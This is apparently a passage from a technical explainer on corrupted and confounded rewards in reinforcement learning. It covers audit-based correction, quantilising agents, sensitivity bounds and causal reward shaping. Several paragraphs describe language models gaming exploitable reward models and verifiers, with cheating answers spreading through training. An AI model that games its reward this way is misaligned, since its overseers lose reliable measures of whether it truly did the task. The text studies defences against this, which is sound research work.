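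The majority vote works only when errors come from where the agent is, as with the wet sensor, and not from what the agent is asking about. If people everywhere overrate the shower, all the observers will agree on the wrong value. Similarly, checking the boat race score from another part of the track would not have revealed that points were a bad measure of progress.

### Auditing a small sample

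An audit is a careful check that gives the true reward but is too expensive to use every time. Designers can audit a few cases and use a reward that is cheap to measure for the rest, but the result depends heavily on how they combine the two.

Let m be the cheap reward, Y the true one, and p the probability of an audit, which is decided at random. The agent receives m if there is no audit, and otherwise

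m + (Y − m)/p

The average is m + p × (Y − m)/p = Y, no matter how biased m is. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to a wrong answer whose true reward is 0, and designers audit 5% of answers. The answer receives 1 if it isn't audited and 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 if it is, so its average reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.

| Use of the audits | Average reward of the wrong answer | Average reward of a right answer with a mark of 1 |
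| --- | --- | --- |
| No audits | 1 | 1 |
| Replace m with Y in audited cases | 0.95 | 1 |
| Correct with the formula | 0 | 1 |

Simply replacing the original mark in audited cases removes only 5% of the bias. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that using an exact verifier on one training step in ten slowed the collapse of their models but didn't prevent it.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tests this kind of correction on a language model learning arithmetic from an exploitable reward model. Wang uses a learned prediction of the true outcome as m, because better predictions make the corrections smaller and less noisy. Training on the reward model alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%. With audits of 5% of answers, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with audits of every answer.

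Audits can take time to expose a new way of cheating. If 1% of a model's answers use it and the model writes 256 answers per step, an audit rate of 5% catches one such answer about every eight steps. If the cheating spreads to half of the answers, audits catch about six per step. The correction becomes stronger as the cheating spreads, provided that the audits can detect it.

Using a mirror-world argument like the earlier one, Wang also proves that some tasks can't do without such checks.

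The choice of what to check can matter as much as how often to check it. Wang considers tasks in which success depends on a combination of hidden events, each partly predicted by an early clue that the agent has to remember. Suppose there are three events, and each clue has a correlation of 0.6 with its event. The result of auditing one event then has the same correlation with that event's clue. The final outcome has no correlation with any single clue, and its correlation with the right combination of all three is only 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so learning from outcomes takes almost eight times as much data as learning from audits.

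In Wang's simulations with four events, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much as learning with audits of the events. In a more complicated task that also required navigation, the method with audits performed better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) covers a different case, in which the agent gets true rewards for its own actions and also has a large supply of machine-predicted rewards. Suppose 100 tries of an action have an average true reward of 0.70 and an average predicted reward of 0.95, while 10,000 similar cases have an average predicted reward of 0.90. The 100 tries were apparently 0.05 luckier than usual, so a better estimate of the true average is 0.65. The adjustment uses only the difference between the two average predictions, so a constant bias in the predictions cancels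 out. In practice, the method gives the adjustment less weight if the predictions are poor. The paper's regret bound is never worse than the best possible bound without predictions, and it is better if the predictions correlate with the true rewards.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes CARE, a method that obtains true labels only for selected questions, uses the model's own answers as labels for others, and drops the rest. CARE gives less weight to labels that seem unreliable. This limits the damage from doubtful labels but does not cancel the bias, so a wrong label with a reliability score of 0.9 still has 90% of the effect it would have at full weight.

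### Choosing at random among good options

Without an independent check, designers can limit how hard the agent optimises. The quantilising agents from the gridworld experiment do this by choosing at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ.

Everitt and colleagues bound regret, as they define it, for an agent that can reach any state and stay there. The bound assumes that at most q of the |S| states are corrupt. It also uses the earlier assumption that good states are plentiful, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. With δ = 0.9, for example, at least a tenth of the states must have a true reward of 0.9 or more.

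At least (1 − δ)|S| states then qualify for the random choice. (A faulty sensor can hide a good state by reading too low, but this uses up one of the q faults, so it doesn't weaken the result.) In the worst case, all q corrupt states qualify and are worth 0, and the others are worth exactly δ. The agent's average true reward is then

δ × ( 1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|) )

A higher δ raises the reward from a good pick but leaves fewer states to choose from, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|). Both factors then equal 1 − √(q/|S|), and since no policy can earn more than 1,

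regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, δ is 0.968 and the maximum regret is about 0.06. With 1,000 states, for example, one is corrupt and at least 32 qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. The guarantee weakens quickly as corrupt states become more common.

| Corrupt states | Best δ | Maximum regret per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
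| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The result depends mostly on the assumption that many states are good. If only one of the 1,000 states were good and one were corrupt, both with high readings, the agent would pick the corrupt one half the time, even though faults were just as rare. The gridworld also broke this assumption, since most of its tiles were worth only 0.1.

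Everitt and colleagues note that randomising would achieve nothing if faults fell on states at random.

In most tasks, an agent can't earn rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Picking at random among policies with high observed rewards isn't safe, because many of them may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues describe, in theory only, a version that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states. It requires estimating the value of every policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies alone.

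Stopping training early also limits optimisation. With a proxy reward model, though, finding where the gold score peaks requires some gold scores, which are a kind of audit.

### Limiting the influence of hidden causes

Confounded records need a different approach, because the recorded rewards may all be correct. An analyst can't determine an action's exact effect from the records, but can calculate a range for it by assuming a limit on how strongly a hidden cause influenced the decisions. This assumption is called a sensitivity model.

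A common version uses the odds of treatment, which are the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. It assumes that knowing the hidden cause would change these odds by at most a factor of Γ. In the hospital where doctors treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, they treated half of all patients, so the overall odds were 1. The odds were 9 for severe patients and 1/9 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 9.

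With Γ = 9, any patient's chance of treatment could have been between 10% and 90%. Each treated patient therefore stands in for between 1.11 (1/0.9) and 10 (1/0.1) patients, and these weights must average 2 because half of all patients were treated. The survival rate with treatment is lowest when every survivor has the smallest weight. Survivors make up 54% of the treated, so the lowest possible rate is 0.54 × 1.11 / 2 = 0.30. Giving the smallest weight to those who died instead produces the highest possible rate, 0.74.

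| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| 9 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.27 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The analyst can't estimate Γ from the records and has to choose it from outside knowledge. At a Γ of 1.5, the two ranges don't overlap, so the analyst would conclude that treatment is harmful. At the correct value of 9, the ranges contain the truth but are too wide to show which option is better.

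The problem grows with the number of decisions. If Γ = 2 at each of 14 steps, the hidden causes could change the odds for a whole sequence by a factor of about 16,000. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) calculate ranges for tasks that continue indefinitely. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) warn in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that even slight confounding at every decision can badly distort an evaluation. They obtain more useful ranges by assuming that confounding affects only one decision.

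### Using upper limits to guide exploration

An agent that can experiment doesn't need the records to settle which action is best. It can use the top of the range to decide what to try, without assuming any value of Γ. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim start from the inequality

true average reward of a ≤ P(a | s) × recorded average + (1 − P(a | s)) × b

where P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took action a in state s, and b is the highest possible reward. The formula trusts the records for cases where the demonstrator took the action and assumes the best possible reward for all others. For treatment in the hospital, it gives 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.77, the same as the top of the range with no limit on Γ.

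They extend this to several steps by changing the Bellman equation. When the demonstrator took a different action, the new equation assumes the highest reward and the best possible next state. The walking robot's true values were 5.0 when unstable and 5.5 when stable, and the resulting upper limits are 9.0 and 9.5. These limits are far too high, but they differ by the correct amount, 0.5, and only differences between states matter in reward shaping.

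Li, Zhang and Bareinboim tested the method on small grids where wind could blow the agent into lava. One demonstrator could feel the wind and took a dangerous route only when the air was still. The records left out the wind, so the dangerous route looked safe. Shaping based on the recorded values slowed learning, while shaping based on the upper limits led the agent to the safe route much sooner. On an open grid without lava, all the shaping methods did about equally well. An agent without shaping learned slowly on every grid, but this comparison is less informative because that agent's algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and these tasks included penalties.

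The successor for continuous control, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, tested its method on 18 simulated tasks in which the learner lacked some of the demonstrator's sensor readings. The scores below are relative to a learner without reward shaping.

| Method | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaping with causal upper limits | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Shaping with ordinary values from the records | 0.85 | 0.85 |
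| No shaping, but with memory of earlier readings | 1.93 | 0.89 |

The gains were largest when the missing reading was important but not essential. A hopping robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle scored 2,762 with causal shaping and 1,450 without it, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with all its sensors. When the robot lost the angles of its torso and all its joints, no method learned to hop properly. The learner with memory had a high mean because it scored very high on a few tasks, but it did worse than the plain learner on most of the others.

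The continuous version also uses approximations, such as averaging over the demonstrator's actions where the exact formula takes a maximum. Its limits may therefore be too low in places, which can slow the agent down without changing the best policy.

### Why these bounds do not cover measurement error

Every bound in the last two sections depends on the recorded reward being correct. These bounds allow for a hidden cause that changes how much weight each record should get, but not for one that makes the recorded reward wrong.

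Suppose a coin flip decides who gets treatment at the hospital that missed deaths among untreated patients. Then Γ is 1, and the range for untreated patients shrinks to a single number, the recorded survival rate of 0.75, although the true rate is 0.55.

Upper limits can fail in the same way if a sensor reads too low. Suppose an action is truly worth 1, the sensor shows 0.2, and the demonstrator took the action half the time. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is below the true value. An agent that used this limit to rule out actions could discard the best one without trying it.

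An analyst can add a separate margin for measurement error. If no recorded reward is off by more than 0.05, the analyst needs to extend the range for a one-step reward by only 0.05 at each end. Over many steps, the margin grows to as much as 0.05/(1 − γ), or 1 with γ = 0.95. The sensor in the shower can show 1 when the true reward is 0, so its margin would have to cover the scale from 0 to 1, and the range would no longer rule out any action.
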